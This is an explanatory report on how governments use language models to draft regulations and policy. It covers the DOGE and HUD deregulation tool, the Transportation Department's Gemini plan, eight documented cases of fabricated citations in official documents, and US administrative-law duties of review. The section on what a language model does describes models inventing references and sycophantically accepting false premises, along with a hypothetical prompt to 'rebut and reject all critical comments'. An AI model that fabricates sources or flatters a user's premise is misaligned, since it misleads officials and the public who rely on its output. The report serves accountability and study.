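# Verification duties when governments use language models to draft binding rules and policy

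## How rules are made and where language models enter

A binding rule is a text with the force of law that a public body makes under powers a legislature has given it. Legislatures tend to write statutes in broad terms and leave the detail to ministries and agencies, so many of the rules an airline or a landlord must follow are in regulations, statutory instruments and by-laws. Governments also publish policy documents, which set out plans, criteria or advice but are not law. Officials have begun to use language models to write both. Language models are AI systems, such as Gemini, GPT and Claude, that produce text by predicting what is likely to follow their input.

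The person who signs a rule is responsible for it, no matter what produced the first draft. Verification duties are the checks that this person and their staff must make before a text takes effect. They must check that the legal wording does what the agency intends, that the evidence exists, and that someone has considered the objections. Some duties come from administrative law, which governs how public bodies make decisions, and others come from governments' instructions to their own staff. Who must make each check depends on how the rule is made.

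### A US federal rule from idea to court

An agency starts from a statute that gives it power to act. Its lawyers, economists and technical experts then write a draft in two parts. The operative text creates rights and duties, and it ends up in the Code of Federal Regulations. The published preamble gives the agency's reasons and evidence and, in the final version, its responses to public comments. The preamble is usually far longer than the operative text.

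Significant drafts go next to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office that reviews them and circulates them to other departments. This review traditionally took up to 90 days. In October 2025 OIRA's acting head, Jeffrey Clark, cut the maximum to 28 days for deregulatory actions with a factual record and 14 days for repeals of rules deemed "facially unlawful", according to The Regulatory Review's *DOGE Is Dead, But Deregulation Is Just Getting Started* (2025).

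The agency then publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and invites comments. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the terms of this procedure, which US law calls notice and comment. A proposal can draw hundreds of thousands or even millions of comments, as Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, writes in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (2026). The agency must consider them and answer the significant ones in the preamble to the final rule. Repealing a rule takes the same steps, and Open Banker's *AI for Federal Rulemaking* adds that the agency must explain why it changed course.

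Agencies can also use shorter procedures. A direct final rule skips the proposal and suits routine changes that nobody is likely to oppose. An interim final rule takes effect on publication, and the agency collects comments afterwards.

In May 2025 the Department of Transportation proposed new procedures for its own rulemaking and allowed 30 days for comment. It published the final version, *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026), on 27 April 2026. The process took more than eleven months, even though the rule largely restored procedures that the department had rescinded in 2021.

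Anyone the rule harms can then sue. A court asks whether the statute authorises the rule, and whether the rule is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The second test includes a duty of reasoned decision-making, which means the agency must have examined the relevant evidence and explained its choice. Judges decide this on the administrative record, the documents the agency had before it when it decided. Courts have issued opinions with errors apparently introduced by AI, then withdrawn and corrected them. According to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* (2025), agencies have much less room to do that because they are usually stuck with the reasoning and record they published. A mistake made early in drafting can still be in the preamble when a judge reads it years later.

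### Statutory instruments and cabinet policy

In the United Kingdom, an Act of Parliament typically gives a minister power to make regulations by statutory instrument. Departmental lawyers draft the instrument, and the department consults where the Act requires it or ministers choose to. The minister signs the instrument and lays it before Parliament with a short explanatory memorandum. Under the negative procedure, it stands unless either House rejects it, normally within 40 days; under the affirmative procedure, both Houses must approve it. Members can almost never amend the wording, so they must accept or reject the whole instrument, including any errors. Courts can strike an instrument down, most obviously when it goes beyond the powers in the Act.

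The process for a policy document is looser and seldom set by statute. One ministry drafts it, others comment, and the cabinet or a cabinet committee approves it for publication, sometimes as a draft for consultation. Ministers who approve a long paper on a crowded agenda in practice trust the drafting ministry to have checked the references.

### What a language model does

A language model works on tokens, fragments of text about the length of a short word. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Because of this randomness, the same question can get different answers. Developers shape the probabilities by training the model on a very large body of human writing, then training it further by rewarding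 answers that people judge helpful.

That procedure does not include looking up sources. A reference to a journal article has a very regular form, with surnames, a year, a title in the field's usual vocabulary, and the name of a journal. If the training text mentions a work often, the most likely continuation may well be the true reference. If it does not, the most likely continuation is text in the form of a reference, and the article may not exist. A reference to a source that does not exist is called a fabricated citation, and readers cannot detect it from the surrounding prose. Ascher warns in a second essay, *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), that how true a text sounds is only loosely related to how accurate it is.

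Many current products search the web or read supplied documents before they answer, which has made invented content rarer but has not eliminated it. Charlotin (2026), in *AI & Law Stuff*, quotes a November report by the outlet Rapporteur that translators at the European Parliament had found references to non-existent laws in texts drafted by members.

Models can agree with false premises for a related reason. A model continues the text of the user's prompt, so if the prompt presupposes that a regulation exceeds its statute, the model is more likely to explain the excess than to dispute it. Training for helpfulness strengthens this tendency, which researchers call sycophancy. Ascher notes that over a long exchange, a model may also gradually come to treat a premise the user introduced as settled. The effect depends on the model and its instructions. Ascher found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, when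 given a standing instruction to be candid, generally declined to argue legal positions that were objectively wrong.

Officials can exploit this tendency. Aida, in *Ticking the Boxes*, imagines an agency that prompts a model to "rebut and reject all critical comments". A model given that order is less likely to report doubts than a junior employee, who might develop them halfway through the drafting.

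### Uses at each stage

The current US administration has pushed the use of AI hardest at the stage of finding rules to repeal. Democracy Forward's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions* reports that a General Services Administration playbook of February 2025 urged agencies to use automation to remove or revise "outdated" rules. The same group, which litigates against the administration, obtained records confirming that the Department of Veterans Affairs had used AI to repeal guidance documents. The Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the paperwork.

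Models also produce supporting analysis. In a post on Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, a proponent of Virginia's regulatory reforms wrote that an AI cost-benefit analysis takes about 20 seconds for a very preliminary version and 15 to 20 minutes for a fuller one that searches the web for studies to cite. The fuller version could include fabricated or misread sources.

Sorting public comments is the oldest use. Contractors once photocopied comments, cut them up and filed the pieces by topic, the regulation scholar Cary Coglianese recalled in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, and software now does this quickly and rather well. Newer tools also assess commenters' views. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether a commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposal, and the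 Transportation Department has an agentic system (one that carries out a chain of steps without a prompt for each) to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. Both examples come from an August 2026 Bloomberg report excerpted in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

Using a language model to answer public comments is a bigger step, because the answers are part of the agency's legal justification for the rule. The most far-reaching plan to do this came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk.

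### The DOGE proposal

Lambert's *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations* reproduces at length a Washington Post report on DOGE slides dated 1 July 2025. DOGE wanted to run roughly 200,000 federal regulations through an AI tool, mark about 100,000 for removal and finish by 20 January 2026. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) received a version of the tool called SweetREX. Slides and a reviewer guide that Democracy Forward obtained through a records request show how it was meant to work.

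According to HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), the software fetched the text of each regulation and the statutes cited as its authority. It then applied nine criteria, which DOGE had written into a prompt of more than 8,000 words. The criteria covered both legal questions, such as whether the rule rested on the best reading of the statute, and policy questions, such as whether costs appeared to outweigh public benefits. The software produced a spreadsheet with one section of regulation per row and a finding on whether the statute required that section.

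Staff marked each row as agree, disagree or exclude. The guide told them to treat the proposed eliminations as "the default case". Keeping a section the tool had marked for deletion required three or four sentences of justification, compared with about one for deleting a section it had marked to keep. The software then used the completed spreadsheet to generate a marked-up regulation, a proposed rule and a direct final rule for lawyers to edit. After the comment period, the software would group the comments by argument. Staff would choose which arguments belonged in the final rule, and they would receive a draft by email within minutes.

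One slide set out the hours a legal team would need per section of regulation, with and without the tool:

| Task | Lawyers alone | Lawyers with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Draft the rulemaking documents | 10 | 0.5 |
| Analyse and respond to 100,000+ comments | 10 | 0.2 |
| Draft the final rule | 10 | 0.5 |

DOGE estimated that the plan would save 93% of staff hours overall. *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, by Ascher and Lewis, is the source of the best-known criticism of the plan, that it left 12 minutes for human review of each proposal and 0.01 seconds for each comment. On the HUD slide, however, the 12 minutes (0.2 hours) is for the comments, and drafting the proposal gets half an hour. Dividing 12 minutes among 100,000 comments gives about 0.007 seconds each, which rounds to 0.01, so both figures probably come from the same cell on the slide.

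FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD* gives different figures, with comment review falling from about 36 hours to 2.4. These look like totals for the whole task, because that reduction matches the 93% saving.

The baseline of ten hours without AI is more doubtful than the saving. To review 100,000 comments in that time, lawyers would have to spend about a third of a second on each, which nobody could do. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that review often took weeks, even on rules the department was trying to hurry.

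### The Transportation Department plan

In January 2026 the news organisation ProPublica reported, based on department records and interviews with six staff members, that the Transportation Department planned to write regulations with its own version of Google's Gemini. More than 100 employees had watched a demonstration in December, at which the presenter reportedly said the model would do 80% to 90% of the work. The general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told a later meeting that it should take no more than 20 minutes to get a draft rule out of Gemini. The goal was to go from idea to a complete draft ready for OIRA in 30 days.

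For the demonstration, the presenter took a topic from the audience and typed its keywords into Gemini. Gemini produced a document that resembled a notice of proposed rulemaking, though one employee recalled that it lacked the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations. By that account, the model wrote a preamble but not the rule itself. The presenter reportedly dismissed most of what goes into preambles as "word salad" and expected staff to catch any errors. According to meeting notes, Zerzan's standard was "good enough".

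### What became of the plans

There is little evidence that either plan has produced law. DOGE claimed in its slides decisions on 1,083 HUD sections in under two weeks and authorship of "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Three HUD employees confirmed to the Post that an AI tool had reviewed at least hundreds of lines of regulation. One of them said the tool had wrongly judged language to be outside the statute several times.

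It is unknown whether any HUD rule then changed. A person familiar with the released records told FedScoop that neither the documents nor the Federal Register shows whether one did, and HUD's public inventory of AI uses does not list the tool. Harper, who covers government secrecy at the Freedom of the Press Foundation, accuses HUD of inventing a privilege to keep its AI records from the public.

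DOGE has since disbanded, and its January 2026 deadline has passed. Ascher and Lewis noted that the wave of submissions DOGE's slides had forecast for autumn 2025 had not reached OIRA. OIRA's *Final Accounting for Fiscal Year 2025 under EO 14192* lists 14 deregulatory actions for HUD and 78 for Transportation. These counts are far below 100,000, but they are a weak test of the tool because one action can remove many sections and the fiscal year ended only three months after the date on the slides.

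A staff member briefed on the matter told ProPublica that the Department of Transportation had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which was unpublished at the time. Bloomberg's August 2026 report focuses on managing comments, and no public reporting up to early December has linked a published transportation rule to Gemini.

### The case for drafting with models

Proponents first point to the limited time available. James Burnham, formerly DOGE's chief attorney, called the creative use of AI "one logical strategy" for an administration with a finite term and a large regulatory agenda. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation argues more narrowly that the Code of Federal Regulations is too large for staff to comb for duplication and for rules that stray from their statutes, and that staff can use a model to find the places worth their attention. It was enthusiastic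 about that use but doubted whether AI summaries that staff look over afterwards would amount to meaningful consideration of comments.

Some arguments for using language models do not depend on wanting fewer rules. Scholars have complained since at least the early 1990s that notice and comment makes agencies slow. Aida, who is sceptical of heavy automation, sets out the argument that models could take over the tedious work and leave officials more time for substance. Staff cuts strengthen this argument. The Department of Transportation has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, and Ascher, a critic of both plans, expects the next administration to have a lot of work and fewer people, and to find even current models useful.

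The speed claims are strongest for producing text. Zerzan's 30 days cover only the work before White House review, the comment period, the reading of comments and any lawsuit. DOGE's former general counsel, quoted by Ascher and Lewis, accepted that agencies would still need human lawyers and policy experts to do "substantial work" after using every available tool.

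## Drafting failures on record and who caught them

Nobody has publicly traced a published rule to HUD's tool or the Transportation Department's use of Gemini, so the evidence about drafting failures comes from other kinds of official documents. The eight main cases are policy papers, scientific assessments and advisory reports. In each one, people outside the responsible body reported references that led to no source or to the wrong one.

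### South Africa's draft AI policy

South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies spent months drafting a national AI policy that proposed a commission, a regulator and an ombudsperson. Any binding regulations would have come later. According to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), the Cabinet approved the draft on 25 March 2026, at a meeting combined with a special sitting on 1 April. The department published it in the Government Gazette on 10 April and gave the public until 10 June to comment.

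On 24 April the organisation Article One wrote to the minister, Solly Malatsi, about problems in South Africa's draft AI policy. The next day the news outlet News24 reported that at least six of the draft's 67 references were fictitious. Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* gives this sequence in its account of a parliamentary hearing in May. News24 had contacted the journals, and editors at three of them, including AI & Society and the South African Journal of Philosophy, confirmed that they had never published the articles, according to The Next Web's *South Africa used AI to write its AI policy*. The number of fictitious references could be higher, because nobody has publicly confirmed that the other 61 are genuine.

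Malatsi withdrew the whole draft on 26 April. He said the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and that the most plausible explanation was AI-generated citations that nobody had properly verified. ITWeb (2026) reported that the formal withdrawal notice appeared in a gazette dated 12 June, two days after the comment period had ended. The draft therefore formally remained open for comment for the whole period.

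At the May hearing, the department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, said two officials, by then suspended, had acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the document. They had not disclosed this during drafting. She also said that staff had translated a Chilean document from Spanish to use as background, and that the references came from it. When the committee's chair asked whether fictitious references had therefore passed from a Chilean document into South African policy, she would not say that they had. An obvious weakness in her explanation is that a Chilean paper would have little reason to cite the South African Journal of Philosophy. If it is even partly right, though, a ministry can pick up fabricated citations from another government's text without asking a model for sources.

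Committee members doubted that two officials could account for a document that had gone through so many hands. Malatsi agreed that there was "both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge", and said the department had relied on staff to disclose their use of AI and had no means of checking what they submitted. Feedback from the minister's side also missed the problems with the references. *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026) reports that Malatsi told a conference in September that his side had been "very, very robust" in its feedback from the first draft onwards.

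The department will write the new draft itself, with advice from an unpaid panel of seven experts whose tasks include assessing the evidence and references. In May it planned to take the draft to Cabinet in November and publish it in January 2027. By September Malatsi was promising only that a draft would reach Cabinet by the end of the financial year in March. The error will have delayed the policy by about a year.

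### The immigration white paper

Four days after Malatsi's withdrawal, a second South African ministry had the same problem on a larger scale. The Department of Home Affairs had produced a white paper, a statement of planned reforms, on citizenship, immigration and refugees. The Cabinet had approved it on 3 April, TechCentral reported. News24 checked the paper's 148 references and found fault with 102, Bettencourt reports in *Home affairs chops bosses for fake AI policy research*.

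Bettencourt calls all 102 "completely fake", which is probably too strong. Legalbrief's *Officials suspended over AI hallucinations in policy paper* (2026) reports that some titles were fictitious and some links led to nonexistent pages, while other entries gave real titles with the wrong authors and dates, or combined two sources that nobody could trace. Jonathan Shock of the University of Cape Town, who examined the document, thought it very likely that someone had used an AI tool to compile the list.

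The Department of Home Affairs describes its response in *Home Affairs suspends two officials over AI use*. It suspended a chief director and a director. It hired one law firm to run the disciplinary process and another to review every policy document the department had produced since 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. It also promised to add AI checks and declarations to its internal approvals.

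Unlike Malatsi, the department kept the text and withdrew only the reference list. It argued that someone had generated the list and attached it afterwards, because the body of the paper does not cite it. That is a fair defence of the policy proposals, which came out of consultation and negotiation between departments, but a poor defence of the paper as a reasoned document. If the body cites none of the 148 entries, readers could not trace any of its factual claims to a source, and the list gave only the appearance of research.

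### The "Make Our Children Healthy Again" report

The US case came almost a year earlier and involved more senior people. President Trump had ordered an assessment of why American children suffer so much chronic illness. A commission of Cabinet officials and government scientists, led by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., released the assessment on 22 May 2025. It had no legal force, but the commission presented it as a basis for policy and was due to publish a follow-up strategy in August.

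A week later the Washington news outlet NOTUS reported, in *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don't Exist*, that seven of the cited sources did not appear to exist. Its reporters had written to the people named as authors. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes said she never wrote the paper on adolescent anxiety attributed to her, and the paediatric lung specialist Harold Farber said the same of one on asthma drugs.

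Tuquero (2025), in *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.’s MAHA report*, divides the seven into four papers that do not exist and three real ones that the commission misdescribed. The examples NOTUS discussed in detail split the same way, so Tuquero may have been counting a different seven. NOTUS also reported that the administration later removed seven references to nonexistent work.

The Washington Post examined all 522 footnotes in the MAHA report for an article that the Daily Herald ran as *White House MAHA Report may have garbled science by using AI*. At least 37 footnotes appeared more than once, and at least 21 links were dead. Some web addresses contained "oaicite", a marker that ChatGPT can leave in its output. Tech Policy Press' *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* later reported dozens of marked footnotes, a stronger claim than the Post's. Even a few markers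 are strong evidence that someone used ChatGPT to gather references, but we can't tell from them whether a model also wrote the prose.

The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, blamed "formatting issues" and referred the question about AI to the health department, which did not answer Tuquero's enquiry. Health department spokespeople said staff had corrected minor errors and the substance was unchanged. The administration kept replacing the online file through that day and into the night, editing or swapping at least 18 citations by NOTUS's count.

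The corrected text does not support the claim that only the formatting was wrong. The original estimated that doctors overprescribe in 25% to 40% of mild asthma cases, but the new version mentioned only "evidence of overprescription". A passage that had linked drug advertising to inappropriate requests from parents now said that advertising "is believed to" encourage use, and cited a 2006 study of data from 1994 to 2001. Another claim was roughly right even though its source did not exist. The original put anxiety symptoms among adolescents at 20% to 25% and depressive symptoms at 15% to 20%, citing the paper Keyes never wrote. The replacement source, a report from the health research organisation KFF, gave 21% and 17%. A reviewer who checked only whether the numbers were plausible would have passed the original claim.

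Some of the new citations were wrong too. The commission had originally supported a claim about psychotherapy with a review that did not study psychotherapy. The corrected version cited an overview by the psychologist Pim Cuijpers, who told NOTUS that this was also a mistake.

### ENISA's threat reports

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, published two non-binding reports in October and November 2025 to advise governments and companies on security threats. Christian Dietrich and Raphael Springer, of the Institute for Internet Security at Germany's Westfälische Hochschule, noticed odd passages and then tried the links in the footnotes. In one report, 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong, according to heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, which relays the magazine Der Spiegel. Dietrich said that clicking once would have been enough to catch the problem, according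 to osna.fm's *EU Cybersecurity Agency's AI Tools Introduce Errors into Reports*.

These footnotes are weaker evidence of invented sources than the South African references, because a link can break when a website moves its pages. The researchers still saw strong signs that an AI system had made up sources, and the agency had not disclosed any use of AI in the reports. ENISA later issued a revised version that corrected some of the links.

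### Advisory reports and consultants

The earliest of the eight cases is from Alaska. In 2024 the state's education commissioner, Deena Bishop, used generative AI to help draft a policy about phones in schools, and the department posted the draft online. The Alaska Beacon, a news site, found that four of the draft's six citations referred to studies that do not exist. Bishop said it was a first draft and she had corrected it before the state board of education met, but the version before the board still contained remnants of the errors. The board's resolution called for a model policy for school districts, so the text created no duties for schools.

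In August 2025 the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador released its Education Accord, a long-term plan for schools led by two university professors. The broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada found at least 15 citations to works that do not exist. One was for a National Film Board film called *Schoolyard Games*. The same entry appears in a university style guide as a made-up example of how to cite a film. The education department acknowledged a small number of potential errors and said corrections would follow.

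That November, The Independent, a local news outlet, reported at least four false citations in the same province's health workforce plan. The consultancy Deloitte had written the plan for nearly C$1.6 million, and the government had released it in May. Deloitte stood by its recommendations and agreed to correct the citations. It said it had not used AI to write the report but had used it selectively to support a small number of research citations.

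Australia's federal employment department paid Deloitte's Australian firm about A$440,000 to review the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations, and published the review in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that do not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October, Deloitte issued a revised version that cut the reference list from 141 entries to 127 and disclosed the use of a GPT-4o model. Deloitte also repaid the last instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

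### Arkansas and other algorithms that made decisions

Accounts of AI failures in government often include cases where a computer system decided what individual people would get, rather than drafting rules or policy. One is the Arkansas case in *AI as ‘Arbitrary’ Intelligence*, published in The Regulatory Review and republished by the Center for Progressive Reform. In 2016, a state agency hired a software company to automate assessing disabled patients' needs. According to the article, the algorithm cut one amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems", and the programme harmed nearly half of the state's Medicaid recipients.

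The Arkansas agency adopted the new method through a binding rule, which people wrote without a language model. In 2017 the state supreme court upheld a temporary order against the method's use. The case depended on whether the agency had given patients proper notice of the change, so the defect was in the procedure.

The article also lists Idaho, Texas, Michigan, Wisconsin and the Department of Homeland Security as having had similar trouble. The best-known Idaho case involved a formula that set care budgets for disabled adults, and the best-known Michigan case involved a system that wrongly accused thousands of unemployed people of fraud. Neither involved a rule drafted by a model. The article gives no details about Texas, Wisconsin or Homeland Security, so its mention of them isn't evidence about drafting either way.

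Two cases from 2026 come closer to law. Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* reports that a US federal judge blocked new conditions on grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. The judge's opinion noted that two of the seven articles cited in the grant documents appeared to be invented and three were missing from the journals named. In South Africa, a commissioner who arbitrates labour disputes relied on a judgment that does not exist when allowing six former Post Office employees to pursue their claims. Broughton (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that the labour court judge thought the commissioner had probably used AI without checking its output. The court called the ruling a "nullity" because insolvency protections barred the claims, not because of the invented judgment.

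### The eight cases compared

| Text | Kind of text | Bad references | Approvals it had passed | Who reported the errors | What the body did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska school phone policy, 2024 | Draft policy | 4 of 6 | Education commissioner | Alaska Beacon | Corrected it, incompletely |
| "Make Our Children Healthy Again" report, May 2025 | Scientific assessment | 7 of 522 nonexistent; many more faulty | Cabinet-level commission | NOTUS | Replaced citations, reworded some claims |
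| Deloitte welfare review, Australia, July 2025 | Consultant's report | 14 of 141 dropped in revision | Deloitte; employment department | Christopher Rudge | Revised it; Deloitte repaid part of the fee |
| Deloitte health workforce plan, Newfoundland and Labrador, May 2025 | Consultant's report | At least 4 | Deloitte; provincial government | The Independent | Deloitte agreed to correct citations |
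| Education Accord, Newfoundland and Labrador, August 2025 | Advisory plan | At least 15 | Its two leaders; provincial government | CBC/Radio-Canada | Promised corrections |
| ENISA threat report, autumn 2025 | Advisory report | 26 of 492 | The agency | Dietrich and Springer | Revised it, corrected some links |
| South African AI policy, April 2026 | Draft policy | At least 6 of 67 | Department; Cabinet | Article One and News24 | Withdrew the whole draft |
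| South African immigration white paper, April 2026 | Policy document | 102 of 148 | Department; Cabinet | News24 | Withdrew the reference list, kept the text |

The proportions are not comparable. News24 counted every reference in the white paper that it could not verify, the figure for the American report includes only sources that do not exist, and the Australian figure is the number of entries missing from Deloitte's revised reference list.

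### Where the errors got through

Where the origin of the errors is known, they mostly entered during editing or referencing. South African officials used ChatGPT while editing the AI policy, someone seems to have added the immigration references after the text was finished, and Deloitte Canada used AI to support citations in a report it says people wrote. A rule that covered only "AI-drafted" documents could have missed all three.

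Cabinet-level approval after drafting did not catch the errors in the South African papers or the American report. Ministers are unlikely to check individual footnotes, but it is more surprising that nobody below them did either. Malatsi said that his department's processes had raised no concern until News24 published its report. Outsiders found the problem in the American report after a week, in the South African AI policy after about two weeks, and in the Newfoundland health plan after six months.

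Journalists first reported six of the eight cases and academics the other two. The public seldom hears of an error that an official corrects before publication, so these cases don't show how often officials catch fabricated citations. In a rare public example of an internal check that worked, translators at the European Parliament noticed references to non-existent laws in members' texts. The eight cases do show that several layers of approval can all miss the same error.

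These cases also do not show how often officials use models. Bishop, Deloitte and the two suspended South African officials acknowledged some use. The White House never did, and Home Affairs spoke of "apparent" hallucinations. Where nobody admitted using AI, observers inferred it from the form of the errors. A ChatGPT marker in a web address is close to proof, a dead link is weak evidence, and a well-formatted reference to an article that a real journal never published lies somewhere between. Fabricated references are also becoming more common in academic papers. The Next Web cites a study in Nature that found at least one potentially invented citation in 2.6% of papers published in 2025, up from 0.3% a year earlier. An official who copies a fabricated reference from such a paper will publish it without having used a model.

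The bigger gap is that some kinds of error are much less likely to be noticed. Anyone with a browser can find out that an article does not exist, but finding out that a real article does not support the claim takes far more work. In the American report, reporters mostly found such errors by asking the researchers. Mariana Figueiro, whose study the commission cited on screens and children's sleep, told NOTUS that the participants had been college students. A wrong definition or missing exception in the operative text of a rule would be even harder to find, because there is no source to look up and no researcher to ask.

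## What administrative law requires of an AI-drafted rule

The US Administrative Procedure Act does not forbid agencies from drafting rules with a language model. Jones and Ünel make this point in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?* and expect courts to treat such a rule like any other. The rule will probably stand if its published reasons are coherent and rest on evidence, but judges will strike it down if the agency ignored key evidence, whether or not anyone used AI. The duties that matter are therefore mostly existing ones, which using a model makes easier to breach.

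### The four faults in State Farm

In 1981 the US highway safety agency repealed a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts. It had concluded that nearly all carmakers would choose detachable belts, so the requirement might save few lives. The insurer State Farm sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court held the repeal arbitrary, mainly because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone.

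Courts still use that judgment's list of four faults, any one of which makes a decision arbitrary. Ascher and Lewis observe that the known weaknesses of language models resemble these faults. The table pairs each fault with an error a model could make in a draft.

| Fault | Typical model error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider | The model brings in considerations that are common in its training text, or in the prompt, but outside the statute | A draft justifies an air quality limit partly by the cost to industry, which the statute excludes |
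| It entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem | The model omits material that did not fit into its input, or that the prompt told it to play down | A summary of a long record leaves out every study of children |
| Its explanation runs counter to the evidence | The model cites a study that does not exist, or a real one that found something else | A preamble claims proven benefits for an untested programme |
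| Its explanation is too implausible to be a difference of view or a product of expertise | The model confidently states something that cannot be true | A draft reports the results of a trial that has not finished |

The air quality example is based on a 2001 Supreme Court ruling that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may not consider costs when it sets national limits for pollutants such as ozone. Public debate about ozone includes many arguments about cost, and a model trained on that debate could easily repeat them.

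In *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law*, Coglianese asked ChatGPT whether the EPA should tighten the ozone limit. ChatGPT recommended a cut from 70 parts per billion to 60 without expressing any doubt. Coglianese argues that an EPA administrator who relied on that answer alone would lose in court. The agency would first have to review the health evidence, compare several limits, including the current one, and explain its choice. Coglianese also found that Gemini reported the winners of two college football games before either had started, and got one wrong.

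Human drafters commit all four faults too, as the highway safety agency did in 1981. The courts are fairly forgiving. In 2021 the Supreme Court let the Federal Communications Commission loosen its limits on media ownership, although the commission had little data on the effects for minority and female owners. The Court required only that the decision be reasonable and reasonably explained. One bad footnote is therefore unlikely to make a rule arbitrary unless the agency's explanation depends on it.

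### Rules that rest on a computer model

Agencies relied on computers for evidence long before language models existed. In 1979 the EPA limited sulphur dioxide from new coal-fired power stations after using a computer model to forecast what different limits would cost and achieve. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to rules, upheld the limits in Sierra Club v. Costle (1981). The judges thought such modelling useful and often essential, but said the agency must publish the model's assumptions and data for comment and admit its uncertainties. They also said responsibility for the policy choice must stay with "the agency rather than the computer".

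Agencies have lost cases on these points. In 1994 the D.C. Circuit rejected the EPA's use of a general model of how gases spread, because the chemical at issue did not behave as the model assumed. In 2007 it struck down parts of a rule on truck drivers' hours because the regulator had not let the public comment on the method behind its crash-risk model and had not explained some of the key steps.

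Ascher and Lewis argue that the same duty covers language models. On their view, an agency would have to explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the output and why it considers the results reliable.

This is convincing where the output is one of the agency's reasons. If HUD repealed a section because its tool had found that no statute required it, the finding would serve the same purpose as the crash-risk forecast, and opponents could challenge the tool's method. It is much less convincing where a lawyer asks a model for a paragraph, checks it and adopts it, because the agency then relies on the evidence in the paragraph and would have to defend that evidence whoever wrote the sentences. No court has made this distinction for language models, but the older cases all concern calculations that agencies offered as evidence.

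An agency that relies on a model's output has to show that the model works. Coglianese thinks this is possible for narrow tasks that a tool repeats many times, because staff can compare its answers with human decisions or real outcomes, and even argues that an agency would almost certainly act arbitrarily if it deliberately ignored a tool proven better than people. But the EPA sets only one national limit per pollutant, so nobody can calculate how often a model gets such limits right. For such decisions, officials would have to do much the same analysis as they do now.

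*Machine Rulemaking*, a student note published in the Harvard Law Review in 2025, tests the duty on a harder example. In its hypothetical, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) trains a model on reports of side effects. The model flags oral drugs with a particular combination of chemical structure and ingredients as dangerous to children. Nobody knows why, and historical data do not confirm the danger, but the model has predicted side effects well in tests. The agency then requires extra testing for those drugs.

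The note concludes that agencies could probably satisfy a court in such cases with data on a model's design, training and testing. It adds that this would sometimes leave the public without the transparency the law is meant to provide, and favours more scrutiny after a rule takes effect. A general-purpose language model would be harder to defend this way because staff use it for thousands of different tasks, and a good score on one is weak evidence of how well it will do another.

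### Whether a rubber stamp is unlawful in itself

Ascher and Lewis argue that a model-written rule could be unlawful if an official signs it almost unread, even if the reasons it gives are sound. The statute lets an agency adopt a rule only after considering the relevant material, and they read this to mean that officials must do the considering. An official who allows only a few minutes for review, as DOGE planned, has given up the duties to deliberate and explain.

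Due process also bars officials from a rulemaking if they have an "unalterably closed mind" on critical questions. Ascher and Lewis know of no case in which a challenger has proved this about a person, but they suggest that a prompt could close a model's "mind" completely. They call their analysis provisional and accept that perhaps no agency will ever simply rubber-stamp a model's draft.

It would be very hard to prove such a case. In the 1930s the Secretary of Agriculture set maximum fees for livestock brokers at the Kansas City stockyards, and the brokers sued repeatedly. In Morgan v. United States (1936), the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", but said that subordinates could sift and analyse the evidence first. On remand the brokers' lawyers questioned the Secretary about how he had studied the record. In 1941 the Court said that this should never have happened,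 and compared officials with judges, who cannot be questioned about how they reached a verdict.

Courts have followed the 1941 decision even where the timing looked suspicious. An FDA commissioner signed a set of vitamin rules 13 days after taking office, and opponents argued that nobody could have absorbed the huge record in that time. In 1974 a federal appeals court in New York refused to let them question the commissioner. Under the presumption of regularity, judges assume officials did their jobs properly unless there is clear evidence otherwise. Judges would start with the same assumption about an agency that spent 12 minutes on a proposal.

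Courts also judge a rule on the reasons the agency gave when it made the decision. This helps a careless official whose text happens to be sound, but if the text is bad, the agency's lawyers cannot supply better reasons later.

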